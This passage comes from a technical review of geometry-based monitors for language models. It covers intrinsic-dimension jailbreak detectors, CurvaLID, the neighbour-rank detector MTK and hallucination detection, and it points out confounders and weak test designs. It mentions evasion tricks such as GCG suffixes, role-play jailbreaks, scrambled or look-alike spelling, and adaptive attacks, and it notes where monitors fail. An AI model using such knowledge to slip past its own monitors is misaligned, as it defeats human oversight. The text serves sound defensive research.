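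The same counting suggests a problem for detectors that compare a prompt with a reference bank. Domenichelli and colleagues use the 1,000 nearest of 15,000 texts, which would put the transition at only 15 different final tokens if the texts were spread evenly over them. Real texts are spread unevenly because many end on a full stop. The neighbours of a prompt that ends on a full stop might all end on one too, while a prompt that ends on a rare word must have neighbours with other final tokens, so the two could get different scores because of their final tokens alone. Nobody has tested this on single prompts. As a precaution, a monitor could read the activation at the closing marker that chat models usually add to every user message, so that every prompt has the same final token.

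### Vocabulary, genre and spelling

Vocabulary also affects the estimate within a single prompt's token cloud. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) studied this with an estimator based on the shortest network of links that connects all the points. In d dimensions, the network's total length grows like the number of points to the power (d − 1)/d, so doubling the number of points multiplies the length by 1.41 in two dimensions and by 1.87 in ten.

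The dataset was about 173,000 texts of at least 150 tokens from a large public collection of human and machine-written texts, and most of the analysis of content used the human-written ones. With activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the estimate rose with the variety of the vocabulary, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.5 for the strongest measures. The estimate fell when neighbouring sentences repeated the same content words, and it hardly changed with sentence structure.

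The estimated dimension varied by up to three across genres. Scientific and technical sources averaged 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and opinion pieces, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. If the harmless half of a test set comes from research papers and the attacks are role-play stories, the two halves will differ in dimension even if harmful intent has no effect.

Odd spelling also changes the estimate. When Pedashenko and colleagues scrambled the inner letters of every word, the median estimate in Gemma rose from 8.7 to 11.2. Replacing a fifth of the letters with look-alike characters raised it to 9.5. Attackers use these tricks to disguise forbidden words, but a harmless text with the same spelling would presumably score just as high. Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on the model. In RoBERTa, an older model that reads text in both directions, the look-alike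 characters lowered the median from 9.1 to 7.9.

### Prompt length

Yung and colleagues considered using a single global dimension for each prompt to detect jailbreaks before they settled on their own detector. They treated the words of a prompt as points and applied an MLE-based estimator. The estimate did not separate attacks from harmless prompts, but it correlated strongly with prompt length (Pearson 0.92, Spearman 0.98). Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" left the Pearson correlation at 0.9.

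These figures probably describe whole datasets rather than individual prompts. Yung and colleagues plotted average length and average dimension for eight datasets, and a rank correlation of 0.98 is what eight averages give when one adjacent pair is out of order. The correlation could be much weaker across individual prompts, but a dataset of long attacks would still get a higher average dimension than a dataset of short questions, regardless of content.

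Small samples explain at least part of the effect. Half of the harmless prompts had no more than about 106 characters, or roughly 20 words, and estimates from so few points are usually too low. In Pedashenko and colleagues' data, estimates varied widely for texts under about 150 tokens and much less for longer ones. Longer prompts also contain more distinct words.

Text length also affects last-token clouds, but not through the number of points, since each text supplies only one. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the highest dimensions for 100-word passages, lower ones for 18-word sentences and the lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words. Longer texts can differ from one another in more ways, though unequal sample sizes may account for some of the gap.

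Cutting every text to the same length removes length as a confounder. Viswanathan and colleagues did this when they studied ordinary text, but in their main detection test they used prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, so attacks and harmless prompts could still differ in length.

### Common words as neighbours

Yung and colleagues also tried estimating a local dimension for each token and averaging over the prompt. They used RoBERTa's vectors, not the protected model's activations. For most datasets, the nearest neighbours were mainly punctuation and common words, so a token's score depended largely on its distance from these.

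The averages were also unstable. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of role-play jailbreaks, had a mean of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 245. AlpacaEval, a set of harmless instructions, had a mean of 13.1 and a standard deviation of 105. A few extreme values could produce such numbers. For example, if 349 of the 350 DAN prompts in the main experiment scored about 11 and one scored about 4,600, the mean and standard deviation would match those reported. The method of moments can give values this large when all the neighbours are almost equally far away.

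Removing common words and punctuation brought every standard deviation down to 2.3 or less. The averages then ranged from 3.9 to 6.1 for the four harmless datasets and from 4.1 to 7.3 for the four sets of attacks. Three of the attack sets averaged slightly higher than all the harmless ones, but the scores of individual prompts overlapped too much for Yung and colleagues to consider the score useful. The small remaining difference could also come from length.

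### Predictability

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the next token, so unexpected text has high surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues compared average surprisal with the dimension of the token cloud for each of their 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens. The two were positively correlated in all four models, from the early layers onwards. In OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta, the Spearman correlation reached about 0.7.

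They explain the link in three steps:

1. The model multiplies each last-layer activation by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. This linear step barely changes the estimated dimension. The correlation between the dimensions before and after it was 0.98 in Llama.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The entropy of these probabilities is the surprisal the model should expect on average. Prompts whose logits had a higher dimension also had a higher average entropy, with a correlation of 0.6.
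3. Over a long prompt, the expected surprisal and the actual surprisal are nearly equal.

Viswanathan and colleagues offer a simplified model to explain the second step. In it, K tokens are possible, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The average entropy is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is 1.93 for ten tokens and 2.60 for 20. Since the probabilities add to 1, they vary in K − 1 dimensions, so entropy grows roughly like the logarithm of the dimension.

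In this model, however, extra dimensions always come with extra candidates for the next token. This need not hold for real text. A transformer that has memorised a varied poem predicts each word with near certainty, yet its activations for the different words could still spread in many directions.

Pedashenko and colleagues give a more formal counterexample. Multiplying all the vectors that enter the final step by the same factor multiplies the logits by that factor but leaves the dimension unchanged. With two possible tokens and logits of 1 and 0, for example, the entropy is 0.58 nats. Multiplying by ten gives logits of 10 and 0 and reduces the entropy to about 0.0005 nats. Dimension alone therefore cannot determine entropy, although Pedashenko and colleagues acknowledge that the two may still be correlated in trained models.

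The measurements by Pedashenko and colleagues also conflict with those of Viswanathan and colleagues. Pedashenko and colleagues found a clear correlation between dimension and the model's prediction loss, but only a weak one after dividing the loss by the number of tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues found a correlation in texts of equal length, so length cannot explain it, but the choice of texts might. Their texts came from the Pile, which includes computer code and other repetitive material, and repetition lowers both surprisal and dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues used mostly prose, and the remaining dependence in their data appeared only in texts with very low dimensions. Running both estimators on both collections would show whether repetitive texts account for the disagreement.

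Experiments that alter a text are better evidence that coherence matters. Shuffling a prompt keeps its length and vocabulary but raises the dimension of its token cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues also replaced between 10 and 100 percent of the words with random ones. The dimension was already higher at 10 percent and mostly stopped rising between 40 and 60 percent. Random replacements also make the vocabulary more varied, so shuffling isolates the effect of coherence better. A harmless prompt with garbled passages, such as badly scanned text, could therefore get a score similar to an attack's.

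### Whether dimension adds anything to surprisal

A language model can compute the surprisal of a prompt's tokens with almost no extra computation. If intrinsic dimension only tracked surprisal, there would be no reason to estimate it for monitoring.

The two quantities are distinct. A correlation of 0.6 means that a linear fit on one explains only 36 percent of the variance in the other. In Llama's middle layers, the relationship reversed when Viswanathan and colleagues used the tuned lens, which reads a provisional next-token prediction from an intermediate layer. Around layer 20, prompts with higher dimension had lower entropy in these predictions, with a correlation of about −0.5. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

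Baroni and colleagues compared sentences with nearly the same words and length. One comparison was between sentences like "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" and harder ones like "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". The harder type had higher surprisal in all six models, and its last-token dimension was higher in the earlier layers. In the later layers the difference in dimension disappeared or, in four of the models, reversed, so surprisal and dimension can rank the same two sets of sentences differently. They suspect that the position of the nested clause matters, because only the easier sentence ends inside one.

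The part of dimension that surprisal doesn't explain could reflect harm, or only genre, vocabulary and sentence structure. One could test this by training a classifier on surprisal and length, then checking whether adding dimension reduces its errors on new prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues describe dimension and tuned-lens entropy as complementary, but they report testing them only in separate classifiers, where entropy did better in most comparisons.

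### A comparison that isolates intent

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary probes, which are small classifiers trained directly on activations, on matched harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-4o wrote the harmless versions by replacing the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had classified almost all the original prompts correctly flagged between 63 and 92 percent of the harmless versions as malicious.

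The probes had evidently learned the typical form of the harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues had the harmless versions reworded, accuracy rose again to between 83 and 100 percent. Alarming vocabulary also caused false positives, at a rate of 40 to 80 percent on safe questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

These results concern ordinary probes, but the same method would work for intrinsic dimension. Each harmful prompt would have to be paired with a harmless one that has the same number of tokens, the same final token, a similarly varied vocabulary, the same genre and about the same average surprisal. Swapping words is not enough, because it can produce slightly ungrammatical prompts such as "How to make a bread", and the odd grammar could itself raise the dimension.

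The test should also separate the request from the jailbreak around it. Each request could have a harmful and a harmless version, each presented with and without the same role-play instructions. If the dimension changes only when the instructions are present, the detector responds to the style of the jailbreak. If it changes with the request while the instructions stay fixed, that is evidence that the detector responds to harmful content. Neither Viswanathan and colleagues nor Yung and colleagues ran such a test.

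Strict matching can also remove part of what makes an attack work. Some jailbreaks depend on a string of gibberish, and comparing them with harmless prompts that contain equally surprising gibberish would remove the feature that makes them detectable. A null result would then mean that dimension does not respond to intent, but a detector based on dimension might still catch these attacks.

A confounded signal can therefore be useful as long as the confounder keeps accompanying harm. If attackers rely on gibberish and ordinary users rarely type it, a gibberish detector is worth having. But the dimension estimate should be compared with direct measures of the confounder, such as prompt length or surprisal. If one of these catches as many attacks at the same false positive rate, the estimate adds computation without improving detection. An operator who uses the estimate would have to keep checking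 that the confounder still accompanies harm in current traffic, for example by measuring how often the monitor flags long harmless documents, fiction and misspelled questions.

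## Detecting jailbreaks and malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether the dimension of a prompt's token cloud can reveal an attack. They estimated the dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a classifier to recognise malicious prompts from these estimates alone. The classifier was right on at least 90 percent of prompts in each of three datasets. CurvaLID, the detector by Yung and colleagues, reached 99 percent accuracy on other data, using features from a separate network. Both figures probably overstate what dimension contributes, because the harmful and harmless prompts in these tests differ in many ways besides harmfulness.

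### A classifier on the dimension profile

Each prompt's profile consists of one GRIDE estimate per layer. The classifier is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of these estimates plus a constant and converts the total s into a probability that the prompt is malicious, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Training fits the weights to labelled examples. Some weights can be negative, so the classifier can respond to a steep drop in dimension between two layers as well as to a high dimension overall. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether attacks have a higher or lower dimension than harmless prompts.

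The three datasets come from Hugging Face. MALICIOUS contains malicious and benign prompts, and JAILBREAK contains jailbreak attempts and benign prompts. The source for ATTACK contained only jailbreaks, so Viswanathan and colleagues added benign texts from the Pile. They used 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, each 500 to 1,000 tokens long. They trained the classifier on 80 percent of the prompts, tested it on the other 20 percent, and repeated this with five different splits.

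They compared the classifier with two guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe content. They trained a second logistic regression on the entropy of the tuned lens's provisional next-token predictions, averaged over a prompt's tokens. This average gives one number per layer, as the dimension does.

| Dataset | Dimension (GRIDE) | Tuned-lens entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
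|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| JAILBREAK | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ATTACK | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Half of the prompts are malicious, so guessing would score 0.50. The two guard models did badly by that standard, but their task was harder. The logistic regressions were trained on thousands of labelled examples from each dataset, while the guard models had to apply their own definitions of unsafe content. A dataset might label a prompt malicious because it tells the model to ignore its instructions, even if nothing in it breaks a content policy. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that labels in public benchmarks can mix toxic or political text with real attacks. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

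Accuracy also doesn't determine the false positive rate. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless prompts that pass. An accuracy of 0.90 could mean that the detector catches 90 percent of attacks and flags 10 percent of harmless prompts, that it catches 80 percent of attacks and flags no harmless prompts, or that it catches every attack and flags 20 percent of harmless prompts. The difference matters to an operator because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is low.

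The entropy classifier is a better comparison because it had the same training examples and the same number of inputs. It outperformed dimension on MALICIOUS and ATTACK, but dimension takes much less computation. Computing the entropies requires converting every token's activation at every layer into scores for Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which takes roughly twice as many multiplications as running the model. For dimension, calculating the distances between all pairs of tokens in a 1,000-token prompt at all 32 layers takes less than 1 percent as many multiplications as running the model. Dimension could therefore be worth using even if it is somewhat less accurate.

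A monitor might not need all the layers. When Viswanathan and colleagues gave the classifier only the first few layers and then added more, its accuracy on ATTACK rose steeply with each added layer and reached about 85 percent by the middle of the network. They suggest that a system could stop processing a suspicious prompt at that point.

They also trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on the others, using the first 15 layers. They describe the transfer as robust, especially after training on MALICIOUS or ATTACK. This is evidence that the classifier learned more than the quirks of one dataset, but the datasets may share some quirks. Viswanathan and colleagues note that engineered prompts often dominate public benchmarks and don't look much like real use. If the attacks in all three datasets are mostly elaborate role-play instructions, a classifier that recognises role-play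 would transfer just as well.

### Harmless texts from another source

The ATTACK dataset confounds harm with genre. Its harmful half consists of instructions to a chatbot, while its harmless half comes from the Pile, a collection of documents such as scientific articles, web pages and computer code. A classifier could separate the two halves by genre without responding to harm, because genre alone can shift the dimension of a token cloud by up to three.

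Length is a less likely explanation for the ATTACK result. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the test on prompts grouped by length into 100-token bands, starting at 100 to 200 tokens. Length can differ only a little between the two halves within a band, yet accuracy on ATTACK was 0.88 or 0.89 in each of the four bands up to 500 tokens.

Estimates from 100 or 200 tokens are much noisier than estimates from 500, so a subtle difference between the two halves should be harder to detect in short prompts. On MALICIOUS, accuracy fell from 0.91 at 400 to 500 tokens to 0.79 at 100 to 200. Accuracy on ATTACK stayed steady, which suggests a difference so large that the extra noise hardly mattered. Two unrelated sources of text could easily differ that much, but a very strong effect of the jailbreaks themselves would produce the same result.

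A control experiment could distinguish these possibilities by training the same classifier to separate Pile texts from long but harmless chatbot prompts. If its accuracy were about 90 percent, the ATTACK result would not be evidence that dimension detects attacks.

The other two datasets took both halves from a single collection, which avoids this problem. But whoever built such a collection may have drawn its harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, so the harmless half deserves the same check.

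### The conflicting results on JAILBREAK

The results by prompt length contradict the main results on one dataset. They are as follows, with no value for the longest JAILBREAK prompts.

| Dataset | Classifier | 100–200 tokens | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | Dimension | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| MALICIOUS | Entropy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
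| JAILBREAK | Dimension | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | – |
| JAILBREAK | Entropy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 | – |
| ATTACK | Dimension | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ATTACK | Entropy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

In the main test on JAILBREAK, dimension scored 0.92 and entropy 0.65. Entropy did better in the length bands, scoring between 0.88 and 0.98, while dimension scored between 0.59 and 0.68.

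Longer prompts could explain part of this, because the main test used prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens and the JAILBREAK bands stop at 500. But dimension's accuracy doesn't rise steadily towards 0.92 across the four bands. Longer prompts also seem unlikely to make entropy so much worse on this dataset, since entropy scored 0.96 and 0.98 on long prompts from the other two datasets.

The simplest explanation is a clerical error that swapped the two JAILBREAK values in the main table. An accuracy of 0.65 for dimension and 0.92 for entropy would fit the results for each length band well. The last column of the length table looks swapped too. On ATTACK, dimension and entropy score 0.88 and 0.97 at 400 to 500 tokens, and exactly the reverse at 500 to 600. On MALICIOUS, dimension rises above entropy in the same column, although entropy is ahead in the main test, which includes prompts of that length.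 Swapping that column's values back makes every row continue its earlier trend.

The paper's text doesn't make clear which values belong to which method. It reports 90 to 95 percent for both, but one of them scored 0.65 on JAILBREAK even if the values were swapped. Viswanathan and colleagues have published their code, so someone could rerun the test to check.

If the values were swapped, entropy beat dimension in every comparison, and the main claim of 90 percent or more fails on one of the three datasets. If they were not, the detector works on long JAILBREAK prompts but is only slightly better than guessing on shorter ones. Either way, it is unreliable on prompts of a few hundred tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates need about 500 tokens to be reliable. None of these tests covers prompts under 100 tokens, which include most one-sentence requests.

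### CurvaLID

CurvaLID does not read the protected model's activations. It computes its scores from a small network of its own and filters prompts before they reach the model. The March 2025 version of the paper describes four steps:

1. RoBERTa supplies a vector for each word of a prompt. A small convolutional network then learns from these vectors which of four harmless datasets a prompt came from. The datasets are Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA, which mostly consist of instructions and test questions.
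2. The last layer before the network's output represents the whole prompt as 128 numbers. CurvaLID uses the distances between this vector and its nearest neighbours to compute a local dimension score, PromptLID.
3. The two convolutional layers still hold a separate vector for each position in the text. From these, CurvaLID computes a curvature score, TextCurv, for every pair of neighbouring words and averages it over each layer.
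4. A second small network receives the two curvature averages and the dimension score, and classifies the prompt as harmful or harmless.

For neighbouring word vectors u and v at an angle θ, the curvature score is

TextCurv = θ / (1/|u| + 1/|v|).

In geometry, the curvature of a path is the angle it turns through divided by the distance travelled. Yung and colleagues replace the distance with the sum of the inverse vector lengths, because they assume that longer word vectors carry more meaning and should count for more. Their score therefore rises with vector length, whereas ordinary curvature halves when a path doubles in size. For example, two vectors at a right angle score 1.57 if both have length 2, and 3.14 if both have length 4.

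TextCurv also uses a different angle from geometric curvature. It takes the angle between word vectors, which mark positions along the path, whereas geometric curvature takes the angle between successive steps. The points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a straight line, so a path through them has no curvature, but the angles between neighbouring vectors are 45 and about 18 degrees. Yung and colleagues prove that the angle between two tangent vectors equals the difference in their directions, but word vectors are not tangents to the path through a sentence. TextCurv is better described as a weighted measure of how much neighbouring words differ, which could still be useful for detection.

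The main experiment used 1,200 harmless prompts, 300 from each of the four datasets, and 1,319 attacks. CurvaLID detected every attack in the test and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the harmless prompts, for an overall accuracy of 0.992. Accuracy was still 0.988 with half as many prompts per dataset, and close to 0.99 on several other kinds of attack. The average dimension score was 19.5 for attacks and 3.5 for harmless prompts. Average curvature was between 33 and 46 percent higher for attacks, depending on the layer and the language model that supplied the word vectors.

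Yung and colleagues also replaced the final classifier with two methods that need no examples of attacks. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and flags points that end up alone after only a few splits. With either method, accuracy fell to about 0.9. That figure is probably a better guide to how CurvaLID would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

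Even the 0.9 may overstate how well CurvaLID handles harmless prompts. The harmless test prompts came from the same four datasets that the convolutional network had learned to tell apart. A prompt unlike those in all four is likely to land far from its neighbours in the network's 128-dimensional space, and isolated points get high dimension scores whatever their content. CurvaLID may therefore be flagging prompts because they are unfamiliar. Testing it on harmless prompts from a fifth source, such as legal documents, poems or customer complaints, would show how often it flags unfamiliar prompts that are harmless.

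The attacks were also unusually uniform. The 349 prompts from GCG, a program that searches for character strings that make a model comply, all shared one "universal" suffix, so a filter for that string would have caught them all. Another 320 attacks pursued eight goals, with 40 prompts for each. A further 300 came from MathAttack, a set of mathematics problems altered to make models give wrong answers. These contain no dangerous request, so catching all 300 shows that CurvaLID can recognise that dataset.

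Yung and colleagues' test in nine other languages has a simpler flaw, because the attacks were in those languages while the harmless prompts came from their four English datasets. Accuracy averaged 99.4 percent, but a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would have scored 100 percent.

Prompt length may also affect the curvature score. The convolutional network needs inputs of equal size, so the method pads short prompts. Away from the edges of the padding, neighbouring positions produce identical vectors, so the angle between them is zero. If the average includes these positions, short prompts get low curvature because of their length. Half of the harmless prompts were shorter than about 20 words, so this could account for some of the difference in curvature between them and longer attacks. The difference was only about 10 percent when curvature was calculated on the original word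 vectors.

Because CurvaLID does not use the protected model, it can work with any model, including commercial ones whose activations outsiders cannot see. Training takes about 15 minutes on one GPU. But we cannot infer from its results whether a jailbreak changes the dimension of the protected model's own activations.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Both detectors follow an idea from research on images. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed that these changes push an image off the surface where natural images lie. The region around the altered image would then extend in more directions, so its local dimension would be higher.

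Their detector works much like the one for prompts. At every layer, it estimates the local dimension of an image's activation from its distances to the nearest neighbours in a random batch of ordinary images. A logistic regression then classifies the image from these estimates. The detector outperformed two earlier ones based on the density of the data and the network's uncertainty. When trained on one kind of attack, it could also detect some others.

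Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) later found, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, that the detector's performance depended heavily on the confidence of the attack, meaning how strongly an altered image makes the network prefer the wrong answer. Training the detector on a mixture of confidence levels gave poor results. It was also ineffective on images that an attacker had created with a different network and then used against the target. Such images still fool the target network, so the high dimension that Ma and colleagues had found was not an essential feature of adversarial examples.

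Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know about it.

These failures may not carry over to language, because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but can change a prompt only in whole tokens. Still, the experiments by Lu and colleagues are a good model for testing prompt detectors. CurvaLID's main test used a single GCG suffix at a single strength, so it could not have revealed a similar sensitivity. That would require suffixes of different strengths, including some optimised against another model.

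Researchers still pursue the geometric approach outside language models. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) look for attacks in the intrinsic dimension of gradients rather than activations. Gradients describe how a model's error would change if its numbers changed slightly. *GeoDetect* (2026) extends geometric detection to models that process images and text together. It reports that adversarial examples stray from the surface on which ordinary examples lie, and that geometric scores can detect this reliably. It also reports that these models' vectors spread unevenly across directions, in a different pattern from those of image-only models. A detector tuned on one kind of model may therefore need recalibrating for another.

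### Neighbour ranks instead of dimension

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector that also compares neighbours at every layer but does not estimate intrinsic dimension. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues observe that a jailbreak combines a forbidden request with text that persuades the model to answer it. They therefore expect its activations to resemble those of forbidden requests at some layers and those of harmless prompts at others, mostly deeper ones. They expect a harmless prompt to stay near other harmless prompts at every layer.

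The detector, MTK for short, has a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks. For a new prompt, it takes the last token's activation at each layer and sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by distance from it. It then finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their positions in this list. If the ten nearest prompts overall are all harmless, they hold positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If ten harmful requests come first and ten harmless prompts follow, the average is 15.5. If the two kinds are evenly mixed nearby, the average is about 11.

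This gives one number per layer. An isolation forest, trained only on the numbers for harmless prompts, flags sequences that look unusual. The operator sets the threshold based on how many false alarms are acceptable.

Ranks and dimension estimates use different information from the same distances. Adding the same amount to every distance raises the estimated dimension but doesn't change the order of the neighbours, so the ranks stay the same. A prompt therefore doesn't get a high rank-based score just for being far from everything. Relabelling all the neighbours from harmless to harmful changes the rank completely but doesn't affect the dimension, because MTK gets its information about harm from these labels and a dimension estimate ignores them.

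The method also does not rely on two of the four premises behind a dimension-based monitor: that activations lie on a smooth surface, and that an estimator can recover that surface's dimension. Despite "manifold" in its name, it only requires that activations of prompts with similar intent tend to lie close together, which is easier to check.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four open models with ten kinds of jailbreak and compared it with seven other detectors. Their main measure was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen jailbreak a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing would give 0.50. MTK averaged 0.940, with results ranging from 0.835 to 0.990, and came first in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. On two models that accept images, it averaged 0.940 and 0.924.

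The jailbreaks were all built from requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions that also supplied part of the reference bank. The bank might therefore have contained a jailbreak's original request, which would be an ideal neighbour for it. A further experiment suggests that this overlap was not decisive. The average score was 0.885 with harmful references from AdvBench alone and 0.884 with harmful references from another dataset. Both scores are well below those with the mixed bank, so the variety of the references seems to matter more than any overlap.

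Zhang and colleagues focus particularly on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" or a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. Ordinary activation probes often fail on such prompts. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of ordinary harmless prompts, MTK caught 95 percent of GCG attacks on Llama 2 7B and flagged only 2 percent of the alarming but harmless prompts. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge each prompt, caught 99 percent of the attacks but flagged 55 percent of these harmless prompts. A classifier on the model's last-layer activations flagged 32 percent of them and caught only 38 percent of the attacks.

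Surprisingly, MTK raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that sound alarming than on ordinary ones. This is probably because 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the alarming test prompts. Many of those test prompts likely closely resembled reference prompts labeled harmless.

To see whether this was an unfair advantage, Zhang and colleagues added prompts from the same benchmark to the other detectors' training data. All seven then wrongly flagged fewer alarming prompts, but six also caught fewer attacks, by 3 to 32 percentage points. One detector's false alarms on these prompts fell from 3 to 1 percent, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 73 to 41 percent. SelfDefend caught as many attacks as before but still wrongly flagged 26 percent of the alarming prompts. The extra examples alone therefore don't explain MTK's lead. It is less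 clear how MTK would treat unfamiliar kinds of alarming prompts. A stricter test would use alarming prompts from a benchmark that contributed nothing to the bank.

MTK also kept catching most attacks when the attackers knew how it worked and tried to evade it, while the earlier detectors in the comparison missed most of them.

The detector's performance drops sharply when false alarms have to be rare. It caught 93 percent of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent, 74 percent at 1 percent, and only 19 percent at 0.1 percent. The two other detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse at 0.1 percent, catching 12 and 3 percent. The accuracies that Viswanathan and colleagues report don't show how a dimension profile would perform at such low false positive rates.

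Zhang and colleagues compared MTK with seven other detectors, none of which uses intrinsic dimension. The published results for MTK and for intrinsic dimension come from different models and prompts. A direct comparison would be simple, because the ranks and the MLE can both be calculated from the same sorted distances. One could compute the MLE from a prompt's nearest references at each layer, give the estimates to the same isolation forest, and check whether this detects any attacks that the ranks miss.

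## Claims about truthfulness and capability

Checking the prompt cannot reveal when a model gives a false answer to a harmless question, so Yin and colleagues scored the answers. They put 2,000 questions from each of four collections to Llama 2 7B and 13B. CoQA and TydiQA-GP supply a passage containing the information needed, while TriviaQA and HotpotQA test what the model remembers. Each answer's score was the MLE at its last-token activation, with 500 of the other answers as neighbours.

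False answers had a higher average dimension than true ones, as Yin and colleagues had expected. In samples of 1,000 answers, the averages for true and false answers were 9.4 and 12.4 on TriviaQA, and 14.5 and 16.6 on CoQA. True answers on CoQA therefore had a higher average dimension than false answers on TriviaQA, so a threshold set on one dataset could fail badly on the other.

### How well the score separated true from false

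Yin and colleagues report AUROC, as the MTK tests do. Here it is the chance that a false answer scores higher than a true one, and guessing would give 0.5. Without worked examples in the prompt, the MLE averaged 0.737 for the 7B model and 0.751 for the 13B model. A variant called GeoMLE raised these averages to 0.746 and 0.764. It repeats the estimate with different numbers of neighbours, fits a curve relating the estimates to neighbourhood size, and extrapolates to size zero.

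The strongest competing method was semantic entropy, which averaged 0.694 and 0.736. Computing it requires having the model answer each question several times (ten in this experiment), grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how evenly they spread across the groups. Local dimension scored slightly higher and takes less computation, because it needs only one answer. But when the prompt contained five worked examples, its lead for the 7B model shrank to 0.01 on TriviaQA and 0.001 on HotpotQA, and semantic entropy did better for the 13B model on HotpotQA.

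An answer counted as true if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. In its usual form, this score penalises extra words. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 against the reference "Paris" and counts as false. The dimension could therefore partly reflect how wordy an answer is. Yin and colleagues report similar results with other ways of labelling the answers, so wordiness is unlikely to explain everything.

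Yin and colleagues attribute the higher dimension of false answers to the mixing of human text, the question, with text from the model. But the model also wrote the true answers, so those mix the same two sources. As evidence, they report that human reference answers had a lower dimension than the model's false answers at every position in the answer, but this compares human with machine text as well as true with false. They also had the model complete a few correct answers from the halfway point, and these mixed answers usually had a higher dimension than either the human or the model version. This suggests that mixing can raise the dimension, but not that false answers involve more mixing than true ones.

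A simpler explanation may be that the detector finds answers that are unusual for the dataset. Detection improved as k grew and was best when the neighbourhood included almost the whole dataset. At that scale the score is hardly local, and isolation alone can raise it. Nobody has compared the score with the average distance to the reference answers, which would be an easy check.

The method also worked with references from another of the four collections, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.77 for the 13B model. The AUROC sometimes improved when the references came from a collection on which the model answered more questions correctly, possibly because false answers stand out more among mostly true ones.

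### Weaker results in 2026

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, tested whether the same method could detect hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. They used five collections of questions, three of which Yin and colleagues had also used, and had a language model judge any answer that did not exactly match the reference answer. Local dimension did little better than guessing. On TriviaQA, where Yin and colleagues had reported 0.771 for the 7B model, it scored 0.50 with both models.

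Part of the problem was that Llama often kept writing after answering, so the last token might belong to a repetition or a change of subject. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each answer cut off after its first sentence. The table gives the average AUROC in both studies. The trained classifiers are small neural networks that learn from labelled activations.

| Study | Model | Local dimension | Semantic entropy | Trained classifier |
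|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.614 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 0.764 | 0.736 | 0.618 |
| Wang and colleagues, whole answer | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.530 | 0.531 | 0.725 |
| Wang and colleagues, first sentence | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.584 | 0.749 | 0.875 |
| Wang and colleagues, whole answer | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.558 | 0.656 | 0.853 |
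| Wang and colleagues, first sentence | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.563 | 0.658 | 0.869 |

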